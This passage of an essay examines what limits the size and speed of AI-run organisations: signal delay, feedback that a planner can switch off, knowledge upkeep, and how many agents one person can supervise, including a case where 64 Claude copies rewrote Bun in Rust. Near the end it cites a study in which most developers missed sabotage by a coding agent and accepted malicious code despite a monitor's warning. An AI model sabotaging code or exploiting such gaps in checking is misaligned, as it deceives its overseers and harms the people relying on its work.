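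Trammell also gives the best reply. If slow communication has been holding research back, faster communication could speed it up more than the usual models predict. Writing and the internet both helped, and AI might help much more, because a laboratory could build one mind four times as large instead of hiring three more researchers. A model that assumes a fixed penalty for dividing up research would then underestimate how fast research could go.

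The parts of a larger mind would still have to exchange information, and some of its reasoning would still have to happen in order, so a larger mind would raise the limit but not remove it. Trammell doesn't estimate the limit. The argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which a sudden surge of AI researchers makes progress almost instantaneous, but it gives little reason to think that today's research is near the limit.

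### How far apart can fast minds be?

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message to the opposite side of the Earth and back takes at least a fifth of a second. People barely notice this on a call. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast would experience that delay as a wait of more than three minutes.

| Distance between the two minds | Shortest round trip | Felt delay at 1,000 times human speed | Felt delay at 1,000,000 times human speed |
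|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 0.000001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |
| 20 kilometers | 0.0002 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20,000 kilometers | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.3 days |

Two minds running at a thousand times human speed have to be within about 20 kilometers of each other to talk as easily as people on opposite sides of the Earth. At a million times human speed, they have to be within 20 meters. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of brain emulations, Robin Hanson expects fast minds to crowd into dense cities, partly because of these signal delays. But computers need power and give off heat, which limits how densely they can be packed.

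Delay also hurts a head office more when conditions change faster, as in Van Zandt and Radner's theory. If AI speeds up everything a firm has to react to, a lot may change in a fifth of a second.

A planet-sized organization is still possible. When letters took months to arrive, European trading companies ran outposts in Asia by letting the people there make most decisions. An AI organization could do the same with copies that share its aims, an advantage those companies lacked. It could also use slower minds. Very roughly, the computing power that runs one copy at a thousand times human speed could run a thousand copies at human speed, and those could talk across the planet without noticing the delay. But each serial step would take them a thousand times as long. An organization that needs both quick serial thinking and constant consultation must fit in a small space.

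### How does a planner find out that it is wrong?

A firm can plan very well for the wrong goal. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a firm as learning at two speeds. Managers respond quickly to detailed measures such as the number of daily users, but these can drift away from anything customers will pay for. The market provides a slower, cruder test that the firm can't escape. Bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result of billions of decisions, so it doesn't show which decision was the mistake.

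AI developers have used the same combination. When DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake, each agent learned from points it earned during a match. An agent that learned only from points might collect many and still lose, but learning only from wins would be extremely slow. DeepMind therefore kept a population of 30 agents and replaced the less successful ones with altered copies of the better ones. This selection adjusted how much each agent valued different kinds of points.

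The planner must not be able to switch off the outside test. Gwern illustrates this with patients who could no longer feel pain and so kept injuring themselves. Researchers made gloves and socks that warned the patients of dangerous pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the harmful thing, and turned it on again. A firm that ran the whole economy could similarly control its own test, because it would set the prices that determined whether it made a profit.

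Such a firm could make its departments compete. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that an AI firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform better. But the head office would still choose how to measure performance, and a mistake in the measure would affect every department at once.

Gwern doesn't claim that large-scale planning fails. Retailers and technology companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and the problems keep getting larger. A good model of the world also reduces the need for feedback. One program that builds such a model learned to balance a pole on a cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods without one can struggle to learn it in 10,000. So Gwern's argument counts against one firm that absorbs everything, but much less against an enormous firm that still has competitors and customers who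 can leave.

Physical experiments are another outside test, and faster thinking can't shorten them. Suppose that developing a battery takes ten rounds, each with a month of planning and a month of testing. Minds a million times as fast would reduce the 20 months to about 10. To finish sooner, the organization would have to run tests side by side. Ten successive yes-or-no tests can pick the best of 1,024 designs by halving the number each time. With enough laboratories, the organization could instead test all 1,024 at once, in a month.

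The need for experiments favors large organizations in some fields, since only they can afford the laboratories. This need is a firmer limit when a single test is slow. Testing directly whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, and a superintelligence could get the answer sooner only if it understood the disease well enough to rely on an earlier sign that the drug works.

### When knowledge goes out of date

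AI might also make it cheaper to buy work from other firms, which could make firms smaller. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, accept that AI should reduce the control loss in Williamson's model and so allow larger hierarchies. But they point out that the model assumes what a firm needs to know stays the same. In law, medicine and software, that knowledge changes quickly, and a firm has to keep rewriting its tools and procedures.

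Klein and Wieczorek argue that the cost of keeping up as knowledge changes rises faster than a firm's size, because a large firm has more old systems and more connections among them. An outside specialist, in legal research for example, can spread that cost over hundreds of clients. They therefore expect AI to enlarge firms in logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge is fairly stable, and to break up firms in fields where knowledge changes faster.

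Their alternative is a "headless" firm, which hires many specialized AI services through a shared technical standard. Each service connects once to the standard instead of to every other service, so 100 services need 100 connections instead of 4,950. The more important cost is checking the results. For a task that involves k services, they estimate it as

bk^γ + dqk²,

where b and d are cost rates, γ is below 1 if the same tests can be used again for different services, and q is the share of services whose results have to agree with one another.

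Suppose b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5. If only 1% of the services have to agree, going from 4 services to 16 triples the work of checking, from 2.2 to 6.6. If half have to agree, the work rises from 10 to 132. The arrangement therefore suits work such as research reports, but Klein and Wieczorek don't expect it to work for a bank's ledger or for safety-critical controls.

The argument about specialists is weaker for a very large organization of AI copies. If keeping up with a field costs $1 million a year, each user's share is $5,000 whether the users are 200 outside clients or 200 departments of one firm. A firm should therefore avoid fields it rarely uses, which limits its breadth more than its size. Klein and Wieczorek also mention that office politics and career worries keep bad internal teams in place, but AI copies needn't have either.

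Klein and Wieczorek's point about connections is stronger. When one part of a firm changes, someone has to check that it still works with the parts that depend on it, even if everyone is loyal. But this work grows faster than the firm only if each part depends on more of the others as the firm grows. Klein and Wieczorek have not tested whether that happens, and they run a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

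### How many robots can one person supervise?

If people stay in charge of an AI organization, their attention limits it much as attention limits how many people a manager can supervise. Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of robots one person can operate, which they call the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes the robots as leverage for the user's attention.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to its best. The fan-out is

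neglect time/interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one operator can attend to ten others while it works, and so can handle 11 robots.

This is an upper limit for identical robots that don't depend on each other. It is higher if the operator tolerates worse work, because the operator can then leave each robot alone for longer.

Operators usually manage fewer robots than such formulas predict. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, attribute this to the difference between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example checks each robot after 12 minutes instead of 30, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5. More capable robots won't help much until people learn to trust them to work alone for longer.

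Software developers now face the same problem with AI agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers and found that most of them typically ran two to four coding sessions at once. Three was the most common number. By the formula, three sessions means that each agent works alone for about twice as long as it needs attention. One developer could spread work over 20 sessions, but only for small, isolated problems.

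Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan the work and see which agent needs attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, it raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Better displays seem to help people track agents more than judge their work.

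Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, explains the low numbers with Amdahl's law. Starting an agent takes one sentence, but someone has to check its work and fit it together with everything else, and that judgment is the serial step. Extra agents only lengthen the queue of work waiting for review, and anyone returning to an agent after a while has to recall what it was doing. Osmani calls this overhead the "orchestration tax" and thinks most developers can properly review the work of only a few agents at a time.

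### One engineer and 64 Claudes

In May 2026, one engineer supervised far more agents than that. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. Bun's team puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

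Even without sleeping, Sumner could have given each of the 64 copies only 56 seconds of attention an hour. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Long and colleagues cite a reading speed of 20 to 40 lines a minute for a focused person, so keeping up would have taken 33 to 65 people.

Sumner instead supervised the process that produced the code. Before it started, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, early on, copies that shared a folder interfered with each other's unsaved changes, so he banned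 the commands responsible.

The Rust version works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of it inside Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices. The team knows of 19 things the translation broke, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one check contained a necessary step, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version users get, so the step was skipped. Copies of one model may be especially likely to miss the same bug.

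Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the main reason not to generalize is that the old program already defined the right behavior and the tests could detect most departures from it. Someone who wants a new product first has to decide what it should do, and can't get that answer from an existing test suite.

### Does longer unattended work remove the limit?

In the fan-out formula, agents that can work alone for ten times as long let one person supervise about ten times as many. But an agent that works for longer also produces more to check. Suppose each agent needs a fixed 3 minutes for instructions, plus r minutes of checking for every minute it has worked. If it works alone for T minutes, the fan-out is

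T/(3 + rT) + 1,

which can never exceed 1 + 1/r.

| Time the agent works alone | No checking | 1 minute of checking per 100 minutes of work | 1 minute per 20 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 hours | 101 | 51 | 17 |
| 50 hours | 1,001 | 91 | 20 |
| No limit | No limit | 101 | 21 |

The table rounds down to whole agents. Letting agents work unattended for longer removes the limit only if nobody checks the results. Otherwise, checking time becomes the new limit, and the only way to supervise many more agents is to check each hour of work faster.

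Developers are already trying to do this. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work and then analyzed online discussions among other developers. They found developers doing three things that Sumner also did: putting more effort into planning, having other agents review the work, and turning advice they keep repeating into reusable instructions.

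Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking AI's work will become the main limit on the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls with the cost of computing, but the human time needed for checking doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They warn that AI reviewers give false confidence because they share blind spots with the AI they review. Automation may also reduce the supply of competent human checkers, since experts learn by doing the junior work that AI takes over first.

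How well this theory fits depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, however long it took to find, so r is close to zero. Checking a business strategy, or whether an AI is pursuing its owner's aims, is much harder. People also check less carefully than the formula assumes. In a study that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them.

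Spot checks can save time, as they do in Calvo and Wellisz's model of supervision. Someone who checks 50 of 1,000 pieces of work at random will almost certainly find a fault if a tenth of the pieces are faulty, but has only a 5% chance of finding it if just one is. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to control common mistakes but a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

This limit, unlike the speed of light, applies only as long as people insist on checking the work. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to stop, because a firm keeps the profit from unchecked work while others bear much of the risk. They recommend liability for damage from unchecked work, which would give firms a reason to keep checking even when it slows their growth.
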